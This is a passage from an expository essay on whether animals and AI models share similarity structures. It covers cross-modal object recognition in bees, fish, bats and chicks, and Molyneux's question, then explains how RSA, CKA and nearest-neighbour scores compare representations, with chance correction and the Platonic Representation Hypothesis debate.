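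Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) found in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* that people tend to judge objects as similar if those objects produce similar activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, although the judgments also depend on distinctions that this activity does not capture.

The study avoids the problem of trained categories, but the researchers still chose the photographs, and a set without faces could not have produced a group of faces. It also compares two primates that both rely on sight and may have inherited the arrangement from a common ancestor, so it provides little evidence about animals with very different senses.

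### Candidate categories, from strongest to weakest

No experiment has tested all the candidate categories on the same range of species, so any ranking is a matter of judgment. The ranking below gives most weight to evidence from different senses and distantly related species, and less to categories that animals used only after training.

1. **Solid objects.** Bats can recognize objects by echo and dolphins by both echo and sight. Bees can pick out objects by movement alone. Srinivasan and Zhang (2003), in *Small Brains, Smart Minds*, describe bees that had to tell a textured ring from a textured disc, each 6 centimetres in front of a background with a similar texture. The shapes became visible only because they seemed to move against the background as a bee approached. Bees failed even after more than 100 rewards, but succeeded at once if they had first practised with black shapes on white.

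2. **Quantity.** Mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects can all tell larger groups of items from smaller ones, according to *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*. The dispute about bees is over whether they use number or some other measure of amount, so it leaves this broader category intact. The evidence for number itself is better in crows. Kirschhock and Nieder (2022), in *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow*, trained crows to look at a display and then give a matching number of pecks. Edge length and outline are less plausible shortcuts here, because pecks have neither.

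3. **Repeated and new.** Bees apply this distinction to colours, patterns and smells, which is impressive transfer. It ranks below quantity because the evidence covers fewer species and a basic drop in response to repeated stimuli could explain it.

4. **Animate and inanimate things, faces and bodies.** These divisions appear in primate brains without any training in sorting, but the best evidence comes from close relatives that use the same sense.

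5. **Particular kinds, such as people, cats or reptiles.** Many species can learn these categories from photographs, but the experimenter usually decided where the boundary lay. The animals' success is better evidence of flexible learning than of a shared way of dividing up the world.

6. **Finer distinctions within a kind.** Humans and monkeys showed no detectable agreement about which human faces are most alike, even though they are fairly close relatives and saw the same photographs.

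## Recognizing with one sense what was learned with another

Bats and bees differ in their brains, needs and ancestry as well as their senses, so any category they share could have several explanations. Testing one animal with two senses removes most of those differences. The animal learns about an object through one sense and then encounters it through another. If it still recognizes the object, its brain must connect information from the two senses. Psychologists call this kind of recognition *cross-modal transfer*.

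The connection could be a single code for shape that both senses feed, or two separate codes with a translation between them. Both arrangements could produce the same choices, so successful transfer shows that the senses are connected but not how.

### What a clean test must rule out

An animal can learn that two sensations go together even if they have nothing in common. *Multimodal Information Processing and Associative Learning in the Insect Brain* (Thiagarajan and Sachse, 2022) describes honeybees that could recall which colour had accompanied a scent when they were rewarded. A clean test of cross-sensory recognition therefore keeps the two senses apart during training. Even then, a bee that has never both seen and felt a certain cube may have learned from other objects to link the look of a sharp edge with its feel. Ruling this out requires an animal that has never used the two senses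 together, which few experiments can arrange.

The test items should also not share a simple cue such as intensity. The psychologist S. S. Stevens suggested that intense stimuli may seem alike in every sense because they all make nerve cells fire more. Spence and Di Stefano (2024), in *Old and new versions of the Molyneux question*, note that nobody has produced evidence for this. If Stevens was right, an animal trained to approach a strong smell might also approach a bright light without recognizing anything about it.

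Failure to transfer is informative only if the animal can tell the items apart with each sense alone. Experimenters also need a group of untrained animals for comparison, because animals may prefer one of the items from the start.

### Cubes and spheres

Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka (2020), in *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres by putting sugar water in one shape and bitter quinine in the other. The experiment used 44 bees, according to BBC Science Focus' *When bees can’t see, the humble bumble can make do*. Some bees learned in the light, with a barrier that let them see the shapes but not touch them. Others learned in darkness, where they could only feel them. When the researchers tested the bees with the other sense, both groups spent more time at the shape that had held sugar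 water.

Solvi and colleagues conclude that this ability requires "modality-independent internal representations", meaning that bees store shape in a form that isn't specific to either sense. In Scientific American's *Bumblebees Solve a 17th-Century Psychological Puzzle*, the zoologist Ludwig Huber argues that the bees may have transferred only the difference between rounded surfaces and sharp edges, without recognizing whole objects. The experiment cannot rule this out, because a cube and a sphere differ in this way. Two shapes with equally sharp edges, such as a cube and a long brick, would make a harder test.

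The philosopher Jonathan Birch raises a different problem in the same article. The bees may already have learned from their nests how straight edges and curved surfaces look and feel. The experiment separated sight and touch only for the test objects, so it could not rule out this earlier learning.

In the published data, bees concentrated less on the rewarded shape when training and testing used different senses than when they used the same one. Translating between two codes could lose information and produce this result, but so could a common code if sight and touch each recorded the shape incompletely. Solvi warned, in Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense and later recognise it*, that the results do not mean bees experience the world as people do.

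### Patterns of scent

Bumblebees can learn how a scent is arranged on a flower. In *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, Lawson, Chittka and colleagues (2018) made artificial flowers from white discs with 24 tiny wells. Eight wells held peppermint oil, arranged in either a circle or a cross. The other 16 held unscented oil, so that the bees could not see which wells made up the pattern. One pattern came with sugar water and the other with quinine. Of the 67 bees that began training, 41 learned the difference, meaning that they took at least eight of ten consecutive drinks from the correct pattern.

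The researchers then offered trained bees unscented paper discs on which red dots formed a circle or a cross, and recorded each bee's first ten landings. Thirty trained bees and 16 untrained bees completed this test. Bees trained on a scented cross landed on visual crosses more often than both untrained bees and bees trained on a scented circle. But bees trained on the circle behaved much like untrained bees. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained 31 other bees with water in place of quinine.

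If the bees had a general code for shape, they should have recognized the circle with the other sense too. Their first landings also showed no clear effect of training, although one landing per bee is limited evidence.

Lawson and colleagues considered whether bees might trace the scented wells one by one to build up a shape, as a person does when feeling an unseen object. The bees did not appear to do this, so the researchers think a simpler explanation is likely. They don't settle on one, but a candidate comes from another of their experiments, in which bees learned to identify a flower in fewer visits when its scent and colour patterns matched than when they conflicted. The researchers propose that a bee moving over the flower receives a series of signals whose timing depends on the arrangement of the spots. Signals from the eyes and antennae meet in the mushroom bodies, parts of the insect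 brain involved in memory, where they could reinforce each other. If scented and visible spots produce similar timing, a bee could transfer the pattern by matching the timing, without any concept of a cross.

### Patterns of warmth

Dark patches on real flowers absorb more sunlight and become warmer than pale ones, so a bee might benefit from connecting patterns of warmth with patterns of colour. Harrap, Lawson and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees*, tested whether bumblebees make this connection. Wires under an artificial flower heated either a ring around its edge or a bar across its middle to about 33°C, while the rest stayed near 25°C. Each bee made 60 visits to learn which pattern came with sugar water. After an unrewarded test and some retraining, it made 20 visits to unheated flowers with a ring or bar drawn in black ink. Other bees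 learned the black patterns first and then visited flowers with the warm ones.

The researchers tested 12 bees in each group and found no transfer in either direction. Among bees trained on warm rings, warm bars or unheated flowers, about half of the responses favoured the drawn ring, as expected by chance. In the opposite direction, bees tended to prefer the warm ring whatever they had learned by sight, and even those trained on unmarked flowers favoured it in 61% of their responses. The bees had learned their original patterns, so the failure was not because they couldn't detect them.

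With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a weak effect. But if bees converted every pattern into one general format, they should recognize a pattern learned with one sense through any other sense that can detect it. The result is evidence against such a format and fits better with links between particular pairs of senses. Harrap and colleagues suggest that scent and sight may be linked because their pathways meet in the mushroom bodies. Bees probably sense warmth mainly with their antennae, which also detect scent and touch, so senses that share an organ do not necessarily have the same links to other senses.

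Another explanation is compatible with a shared code between the senses. A bee may learn only that warmth near the edge goes with sugar and never represent the ring as a whole, in which case it would have no shape to transfer.

### Electric fish, dolphins and bats

The elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, surrounds itself with a weak electric field and detects how nearby objects distort it. The distortions carry information about an object's shape, size and location, according to *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*. They also carry information about its electrical resistance and capacitance, which helps the fish tell living things from non-living ones. The fish can also see an object's shape, but it can't directly see those electrical properties.

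*The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface for Active Electrolocation* describes experiments in which mormyrid fish learned to distinguish objects using only sight or only the electric sense. The fish could then recognize a learned object with the other sense, even though they had never perceived it with that sense before. The objects differed in shape but had equal volumes, so the fish could not have relied on volume.

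Dolphins can match objects between sight and echolocation, and BBC Science Focus lists rats and primates among the other animals that can recognize objects across senses. These results support the idea that an animal can recognize the same object from very different signals. But animals that have used both senses for much of their lives have had many chances to learn how the signals correspond.

The best evidence on how bats switch between sight and echo concerns places. Egyptian fruit bats have good eyesight and also echolocate. In *Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing*, bats that started training in the dark failed to find a perch at a fixed location over hundreds of trials. Other bats practised in the light before being tested in the dark. When the experimenters moved the perch 15 centimetres, these bats landed on it in half the trials and aimed their sonar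 at its new position in only 5%. They seem to have relied on a location they remembered from the light. However, the bats could use both senses in the light, so this is not a clean case of transfer from sight to echo.

### One map or two in the bat's brain

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains *place cells*. Each is active mainly when the animal is in a particular spot, so together the cells form a kind of map. A 2016 study compared these maps in Egyptian fruit bats flying by sight and by echo. The bats flew back and forth between two landing balls along a 1.5-metre route. In the light, loud noise masked their echoes. In the dark, they had to echolocate, and fans blew away any scent trails.

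Although the bats did the same task in the light and in the dark, their brains mapped the room differently. In an area of the hippocampus called CA1, most cells were active in both conditions, but many fired in different places. A cell's map in the light was not significantly more similar to its own map in the dark than to the map of an unrelated cell. In the subiculum, a neighbouring area, 16 of 27 cells were active in only one condition. The maps were also sharper when the bats used sight, which has about seven times finer resolution than echolocation. The researchers concluded that the bat's brain holds something like an atlas, with different maps of the same room for different senses.

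Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022) challenge that interpretation in *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats*. They tracked CA1 cells while bats flew freely around a larger room, with the lights on for 20 minutes, off for 20 and on again for 20. At first, the maps seemed to change with the lighting, as in the earlier experiment. But the bats also favoured different routes in the dark, and a bat's movements affect the activity of its place cells. When the researchers compared only flights along the same routes, they found no significant difference between the cells' stability across lighting conditions and their stability within one condition.

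This does not settle the dispute. Only two bats took part in the lighting test, and they may still have been able to see a little, because 0.08 lux of light remained when the lights were off, compared with a millionth of a lux in the earlier experiment. Changes of route also seem less likely to explain the 2016 result, because those bats flew along a set track at similar speeds in both conditions. Liberti and colleagues did not record from the subiculum, where many cells switched off completely in the earlier experiment.

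If the 2016 interpretation is right, bats can perform the same task in the same room with two different internal codes. They would then need a way to match the two codes before they could use in the dark what they had learned in the light. The 2016 team suggested that this matching might happen outside the hippocampus. If Liberti and colleagues are right, bats use much the same CA1 code in the light and in the dark. The bats' behaviour fits either account.

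### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke to imagine a person born blind who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If that person gained sight, would they know at once which was which by looking? Molyneux and Locke thought not, but Leibniz disagreed. This would be an unusually clean test, because the person has never seen and touched anything at the same time.

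Surgery on people born with cataracts has made a version of the test possible. Spence and Di Stefano describe a 2011 experiment in which Held and colleagues tested five children within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye. Each child saw or felt a shape resembling a Lego construction and then had to pick it out from two, so guessing would give 50%. The children scored 98% when they learned and chose by sight, and 92% when they did both by touch. When they felt the first shape and chose by sight, they scored only 58%. Held and colleagues judged that the answer to Molyneux's question was probably no.

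The link appeared quickly. Within five days of the first test, three of the children tried again and scored about 80%, although they had not practised the task in between. They may have learned how the two senses correspond through ordinary experience of seeing and handling things.

The children may also have still been learning to see. The test shapes were more complicated than a cube and a sphere, and people who have recently gained sight have trouble perceiving three-dimensional form. In another study, a patient with surgically restored sight identified three-dimensional shapes perfectly when the images simulated motion. If the children could not yet form a proper visual representation of the shapes, they had nothing to compare with what they had felt. Their 98% score by sight alone counts against this explanation, but they might have achieved it by matching flat outlines.

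Chicks avoid some of these difficulties because they can see and walk soon after hatching. Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, hatched chicks in darkness and gave them either smooth or bumpy objects to touch for 24 hours. When the chicks first saw such objects, those that had touched smooth ones approached the smooth object more than those that had touched bumpy ones did. Chicks therefore seem to have some link between touch and sight before they have used the two senses together. The test used a simple difference in texture, so it doesn't show whether chicks could do the same with complex shapes.

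Recognition at first sight has two possible explanations. The animal may have inherited a connection between the senses, which evolved in ancestors that used both. Or, as the philosopher Gareth Evans argued, what the animal sees may be enough like what it has felt that it notices the resemblance without an inborn connection. Spence and Di Stefano doubt that similarity between senses is as straightforward as similarity within one.

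This distinction matters for AI models trained separately, one on pictures and another on text. They have no equivalent of the children's five days of seeing and touching the same things, and no inherited connection between the two kinds of input. Developers can supply joint experience by training models on matched pairs, such as pictures with captions, but any agreement that results may come from the pairing. People born blind can also learn about colour from what others say, but this depends on someone who can see. Evans's suggestion is the closest parallel for models trained apart. Applied to them, it would require their representations to resemble each other before anyone had matched a single picture with a word.

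## How two similarity spaces are compared

If one model turns a picture into 768 numbers and another turns a caption into 4,096, no number in the first list obviously corresponds to one in the second, so it is unclear what it would mean for the two representations to be similar. Philosophers debated a version of this problem in the 1990s, and a method from that debate is close to what AI researchers use now.

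### Comparing spaces that have different axes

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a concept's meaning depends on its position in a space of brain activity with one axis for each neuron. *Neurosemantics* (2007) describes concepts as points, regions or trajectories in such spaces. Similar concepts lie close together.

In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that concepts can be compared by their positions in a similarity space only within a single mind. To tell whether one person's concept of a flower is close to another's, we have to put both concepts in the same space, and two spaces can be the same only if they have the same dimensions. A bat's space might have an axis for echo delay, and a bee's one for ultraviolet light. Matching the axes by meaning wouldn't help, because we would already need to be able to tell when two minds mean the same thing.

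Churchland answered that distances between points can match even if the axes don't. Two maps of the same towns may use different grids, scales and orientations, but they show the same arrangement if the distances are in the same proportions. The number of dimensions can differ too, since a flat triangle keeps its shape inside a three-dimensional room.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, tested this idea on small neural networks that learned to name colours. They had light readings from 627 samples, each of them red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Every network had a hidden layer of three artificial neurons between its inputs and its five outputs, one for each colour name. The networks received the samples in four formats, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the sensory systems of different species:

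| Format | What the network received |
|---|---|
| Real | The light's intensity at 12 wavelengths, as numbers between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | The same 12 intensities, as 96 binary digits |
| Gaussian | The same 12 intensities, each spread over five inputs |
| Sequential | The sample's position in the list, as three digits |

The sequential format contained no light readings, but it listed the reds first, then the yellows and so on, so a sample's position was a clue to its colour.

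Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each format. They recorded the activity of the hidden neurons for every sample, measured the distance between every pair of samples, and correlated the distances in one network with those in another. Networks trained on the same format had correlations above 0.87. Networks trained on different formats had correlations above 0.8, except for somewhat lower ones involving the sequential format.

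Much of this agreement was already present in the inputs. Before learning, distances in the real and Gaussian formats had a correlation of nearly 1, and those in the binary format had a correlation of about 0.6 with each. The sequential format is a better test because its distances were almost unrelated to the others. In a second experiment, networks that received light readings and networks that received list positions had a correlation of only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. The number of hidden neurons mattered much less. Networks that shared a format had an average correlation of 0.93, even though their number of hidden neurons varied from three to ten.

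Every network also learned the same five colour names, so training pushed all of them to group the samples the same way. The experiment supports Churchland's point that researchers can compare distances without common axes. It does not show whether networks with different inputs would find the same categories without being given the names.

### What the objectors could still reply

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had answered a different question. The axes in Laakso and Cottrell's networks stood for neurons, whereas the axes that matter for meaning stand for properties, such as how heavy or how animate a thing is. Similar states in two brains might not have similar meanings, and Churchland had given no argument that they do.

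Suppose two people agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also believes rocks are more animate than turtles. They match on the three axes they share, but it would be odd to say they have the same concept of a rock. Comparing distances could reveal the disagreement, but only if the test items included something like a turtle.

Fodor and Lepore also point out that things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter a great deal which respect it is. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may be very similar to one without. We can't determine from a single score for overall similarity whether two systems treat that difference the same way.

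Laakso and Cottrell's method also requires the researcher to know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. They knew this because every network had processed the same samples. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, tried to do without this knowledge. Their program matches the concepts of two systems using only the similarities within each system, much as a person might line up two maps without place names. Simulations showed that this can work, but the program did better when it also had information from outside the systems, such as labels.

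### Three common measures

The measures AI researchers use most often all rely on known pairs. Suppose systems A and B have processed the same *m* items, or matched items such as pictures and their captions.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) is the method that Kriegeskorte and colleagues used to compare monkey and human brains. With *D* for the dissimilarity of two items, its formula is

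RSA = corr(*D*_A(*i*, *j*), *D*_B(*i*, *j*)) over all pairs *i* < *j*

Researchers can measure dissimilarity in different ways, and Laakso and Cottrell used straight-line distance. With any measure, RSA gives two systems a high score when their large and small dissimilarities fall on the same pairs. The score does not depend on the roles of individual neurons, as Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) note in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*. With straight-line distances, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a system's representations does not change the score either.

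RSA also does not account for how each system arrived at its dissimilarities. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that incorrect inferences about mechanism could explain the contradictory findings of RSA studies comparing deep neural networks with primate vision.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares inner products instead of distances. First, shift each system's vectors so that their average is zero. Then let *K*(*i*, *j*) be the inner product of the vectors for items *i* and *j*, and calculate

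CKA = Σ *K*_A(*i*, *j*) *K*_B(*i*, *j*) / √(Σ *K*_A(*i*, *j*)² × Σ *K*_B(*i*, *j*)²)

where each sum covers every *i* and *j*. The inner product is positive when two items differ from the average in roughly the same direction, and negative when they differ in opposite directions. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and rewards agreement about the largest differences among the items, because large inner products dominate the sums. It ignores rotation and overall scale, but not uneven stretching. If the distances in one system were the square roots of those in the other, both systems would put all the pairs in the same order, but *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that a distortion of this kind can lower CKA.

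The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the measure that Huh and colleagues used for their main results. For each item *i*, find the set *N*(*i*) of its *k* closest neighbours in each system, and count how many neighbours are in both sets:

score = (1/*mk*) Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)|

A score of 1 means that every neighbour is the same in both systems. The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, their order within the set, or anything outside the set.

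### Eight items and two sensors

The same two systems can score as similar on one of these measures and dissimilar on another. Suppose eight items differ in three properties, *z*, *u* and *v*, each either 0 or 1. Sensor X reads (3*z*, *u*) and sensor Y reads (3*z*, *v*). Both sensors respond strongly to *z*, which might be whether an item is large. Only X detects *u*, perhaps whether the item reflects ultraviolet light, and only Y detects *v*, perhaps whether the item is hollow.

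The squared distances from item (0, 0, 0) to the other seven are:

| Other item (*z*, *u*, *v*) | Sensor X | Sensor Y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 9 | 10 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 10 | 9 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 10 | 10 |

Starting from any other item gives the same seven pairs of numbers, so the table represents all 28 pairs of items.

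Sensor X does not distinguish (0, 0, 0) from (0, 0, 1), so they are nearest neighbours for that sensor. For sensor Y, the nearest neighbour of (0, 0, 0) is (0, 1, 0). The two sensors give different nearest neighbours for every item in this way, so with *k* = 1 the nearest-neighbour score is 0. With *k* = 3, each item's neighbours are the three other items with the same *z* for both sensors, and the score is 1. The squared distances have a correlation of about 0.985, and CKA is about 0.988. Without squaring, the correlation between the distances falls to 0.90.

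The high correlations come from the wide gap between items with different values of *z*. Among the 12 pairs that share a value of *z*, the correlation between the squared distances is −0.5. The sensors' distances therefore match in coarse structure but conflict in fine structure. The monkey and human brains showed a milder version of this pattern.

The example also shows how matching without labels can fail. If someone removed the items' names and lined up the two spaces by distance alone, the fit would be perfect, because *u* has the same role in X as *v* has in Y. But any perfect fit would pair at least four of the eight items with the wrong item.

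### Correcting for chance

A raw score means little until we know what unrelated systems would score. With eight items and *k* = 3, random neighbours would agree 43% of the time on average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why chance scores tend to be higher for larger models.

The first is width, the number of values in each representation. For unrelated random representations with *d* values and *n* items, CKA is roughly *d*/*n* when that ratio is small. Larger models usually have a larger *d*, so their CKA can rise even if their representations are unrelated. With *k* neighbours, the nearest-neighbour score has a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1), which does not depend on width. For 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, it is about 0.01.

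Depth has a similar effect. A model processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own representation. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the correspondence between items, so that each picture went with a random caption. The models' representations stayed the same, but any real relationship between the pairs disappeared. When the original score was the highest across all layers, they applied the same shuffle to every layer of one model and again took the highest score. After many shuffles, they set a threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and calculated

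calibrated score = max((*s* − *τ*)/(*s*_max − *τ*), 0)

where *s* is the original score and *s*_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. If *τ* is 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, a score of 0.4 becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs, each consisting of a vision model and a language model. They used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with their captions, the same kind of data that Huh and colleagues used. The evidence for convergence was that more capable language models had higher similarity scores with vision models. The table gives the correlation between language-model capability and each score. Procrustes distance, one of the measures, is based on how closely one space can be rotated to fit the other.

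| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the evidence that the overall arrangements were converging therefore disappeared, while the evidence from neighbours remained. The loss of the CKA trend was less surprising because Huh and colleagues had reported only a very weak one, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared video models with language models. Corrected CKA showed no trend, but neighbour agreement rose with language-model capability when the video model was large enough.

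After correction, a version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby items found no agreement between the models' distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on which items are near which. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because identical distances guarantee identical neighbours but not the reverse.

Beating the shuffled scores shows that the two spaces are related, but not how. In the eight-item example, a shuffle produces perfect agreement at *k* = 3 only once in 35 times on average, so the sensors would pass this test because of *z* alone. The test also assumes that items are interchangeable. If a collection contains clusters of related items, researchers need to shuffle in a way that preserves the clusters.

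Bangachev and colleagues suggest a reason why models might share neighbours but not distances. In their account, each item has a few attributes from a long list, and capable models represent the same attributes but give them different weights. Two items with many attributes in common would then be neighbours in every such model, although the distance between them would vary from model to model.

They also offer another explanation for the effect of width. A wider model has more room to represent attributes in nearly perpendicular directions, which reduces interference between them and could make wide models genuinely more alike. The correction does not depend on which explanation is right, because it estimates the chance level by shuffling the models' actual representations.

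### A lattice of criteria

*From Plato to Aristotle*, from October 2026, proposes replacing the single score with a set of criteria that a pair of models can pass or fail. A criterion specifies which relation between items to compare, how much error to allow, and details such as the number of neighbours and the choice of layers. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. If no error is allowed and no two distances are tied, some of the main criteria run from strongest to weakest as follows:

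1. The models have the same distances.
2. They have the same distances after rescaling.
3. They put all the distances in the same order.
4. For each item, they rank the other items in the same order of closeness.
5. For each item, they have the same *k* nearest neighbours.

Other criteria, such as whether two models have the same *minimum spanning tree*, do not fit on this ladder. This tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. Two models can match on their trees or on their neighbours without matching on both. The criteria therefore form a branching structure, which mathematicians call a lattice.

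On this scheme, the Platonic hypothesis amounts to a claim about the top of the lattice, but its main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours, which is near the bottom. Another of the four conflicting studies used spanning trees as evidence that global structure converges. *From Plato to Aristotle* finds that about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models share connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the result for *k* = 1.

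The paper also disputes how much Gröger and colleagues' correction shows about CKA. Unlike the chance level of the nearest-neighbour score, CKA's chance level varies between layers. If researchers take the highest score across layers and then correct it, the layer with the highest chance level largely determines the threshold, even if the highest real score came from another layer. The threshold can then rise faster with model size than the score does.

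In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this correction changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. The LLaMA-1 trend is based on only three model sizes, so it could easily be due to chance. In the Pythia family, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When the researchers compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, the CKA trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

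The trend in neighbour agreement can also depend on how it is measured. In the BLOOMZ family, larger models agreed more with vision models when researchers followed Huh and colleagues in clipping extreme values and then scaling every vector to the same length. When they skipped the clipping, the rank correlation between model size and neighbour agreement in the middle layers fell from 0.84 to −0.92. The agreement score also depends on the number of pictures and captions in the test set.

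Vision and language models differ in the order of their distances as well as the sizes, so differently stretched scales alone can't explain why neighbour agreement is high while CKA is low. The researchers tested this by predicting one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that never fell. If both models had ranked all the distances identically, the curve would have fitted perfectly, but it typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than the line did.

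Even models that learn the same task from the same kind of data can fail the stronger criteria. The researchers trained simple networks to compress and reconstruct inputs, starting from different random settings. With ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs at any training-set size met the tolerances for neighbours, distances or CKA. With an added penalty on large weights, pairs reliably met all three once the networks had at least 4,096 training examples. In a separate test of image-recognition networks trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without the penalty.

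## When learners with different inputs must share a variable

A high similarity score shows that two systems agree, but not why, or whether another pair will. Two mathematical arguments address these questions. According to the first, learners with different sensors will end up with the same similarity space. The second supports only a weaker conclusion, that one learner's variable can be worked out from another's. Both depend on assumptions about what the sensors pick up, and those assumptions often don't hold for real sensors.

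### Learning what occurs together

Huh and colleagues begin with an idealized world that consists of a sequence of events, *z*. An observation function turns each event into a measurement, such as an image or a sentence. The learner receives only the measurements and must distinguish *positive pairs*, which are close together in time, from *negative pairs*, which are picked at random. This is a form of *contrastive learning*.

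The learner assigns a vector to each observation and uses the inner product of two vectors as its score for the pair. A good score should reflect the odds that the pair is positive, which depend on how much more often the pair occurs close together than it would by chance. Apart from a constant, the best possible score is the *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

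Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a positive pair consists of *a* and then *b*, and *P*(*a*) is how often *a* occurs overall. If *a* and *b* each account for 10% of observations, the pair would have a probability of 1% by chance. If its actual probability is 4%, the PMI is log 4. A pair that occurs exactly as often as chance predicts has a PMI of zero.

Now suppose that observation is one-to-one, so that every event has its own image and its own sentence. A camera then does nothing more than rename the events, and renaming things does not change how often they occur together. The PMI of two images therefore equals the PMI of the two events behind them, and the same goes for sentences. For an image learner *f*_X and a text learner *f*_Y,

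⟨*f*_X(*x*ₐ), *f*_X(*x*_b)⟩ − *c*_X = PMI(*z*ₐ, *z*_b) = ⟨*f*_Y(*y*ₐ), *f*_Y(*y*_b)⟩ − *c*_Y

The constants *c*_X and *c*_Y cancel when we calculate distances, so the two learners have exactly the same distances between events, although neither has encountered the other's data.

The argument also needs the world to be "smooth enough", because inner products cannot reproduce every possible table of scores. Huh and colleagues prove that inner products can reproduce the PMIs if each event recurs close to itself often enough and the PMIs between different events all lie in a narrow range at or below zero. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the argument may still hold in worlds that violate it, such as one where thunder accompanies lightning more often than chance.

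### When a sensor merges events

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation strictly holds only when each observation preserves all the information in the event, which requires a one-to-one mapping from events to observations. No animal sense or camera has such a mapping. In colour vision, for example, physically different mixtures of light, called metamers, look identical.

A learner whose sensor merges events can still learn PMI perfectly, but only the PMI of the merged events. In the eight-item example from the previous section, sensor X reads *z* and *u*, and sensor Y reads *z* and *v*. Suppose that the two items in a positive pair have the same *z* 95% of the time, the same *u* 80% of the time and the same *v* 80% of the time, and that these matches are independent of each other. For each kind of pair, the table compares how often it occurs with how often it would occur by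 chance. The "private" property is *u* for sensor X and *v* for sensor Y.

| *z* | Private property | Actual frequency ÷ chance frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 3.04 |
| Same | Different | 0.76 |
| Different | Same | 0.16 |
| Different | Different | 0.04 |

PMI is the logarithm of the last column. Two items that differ only in *u* have a ratio of 0.76 for learner X but 3.04 for learner Y, because Y cannot distinguish them. If the items differ only in *v*, the ratio is 3.04 for X and 0.76 for Y. More data would not help, because both learners already have the best possible scores for their inputs.

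Yet both learners give every pair with the same *z* a higher score than any pair with different values of *z*. They produce the same two main groups but differ in which items they place closest together within each group. In this case the world determines the groups, because *z* dominates whenever it changes less often than *u* and *v*, however strongly the sensors respond to it.

The choice of positive pairs also matters. If *u* were equally likely to match or differ within a positive pair, it would not affect the PMI, and learner X would ignore it. If the same were true of *v* for learner Y, the two learners would agree completely.

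*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give similar representations to the two members of a positive pair. In the paper's model, each observation contains the state of the world plus some detail of its own, such as the wording of a caption. The paper shows that separately trained encoders, one per modality, can agree up to a rotation if each positive pair consists of two separate observations of related states, such as two captions of the same photograph. If the pair is instead two altered copies of one caption, both copies keep some of its wording. The encoder may then use part of its capacity to represent that wording, and no rotation can match this part of the representation to anything in an image.

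They tested this with photographs that had five captions each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scene explained 0.80 of an encoder's representation when the encoder trained on pairs of different captions, and 0.66 when it trained on altered copies of one caption. The figure was 0.61 for a model trained to predict the next word.

The theorem allows observations to contain extra detail, but it requires each one to determine the state of the world completely. A caption rarely determines everything about the scene in a photograph. Balestriero and LeCun list lossy observation as a limitation of their work and say that this case remains open. Their method also requires knowing which captions describe the same scene, and in this test that information came from the images.

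### The information cap

Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker hypothesis for inputs that are not one-to-one. Models would converge fully if they had enough capacity and their inputs carried enough information. Otherwise, their agreement would rise only to a limit set by their capacity and the *mutual information* between the inputs, which is how much one input reveals about the other.

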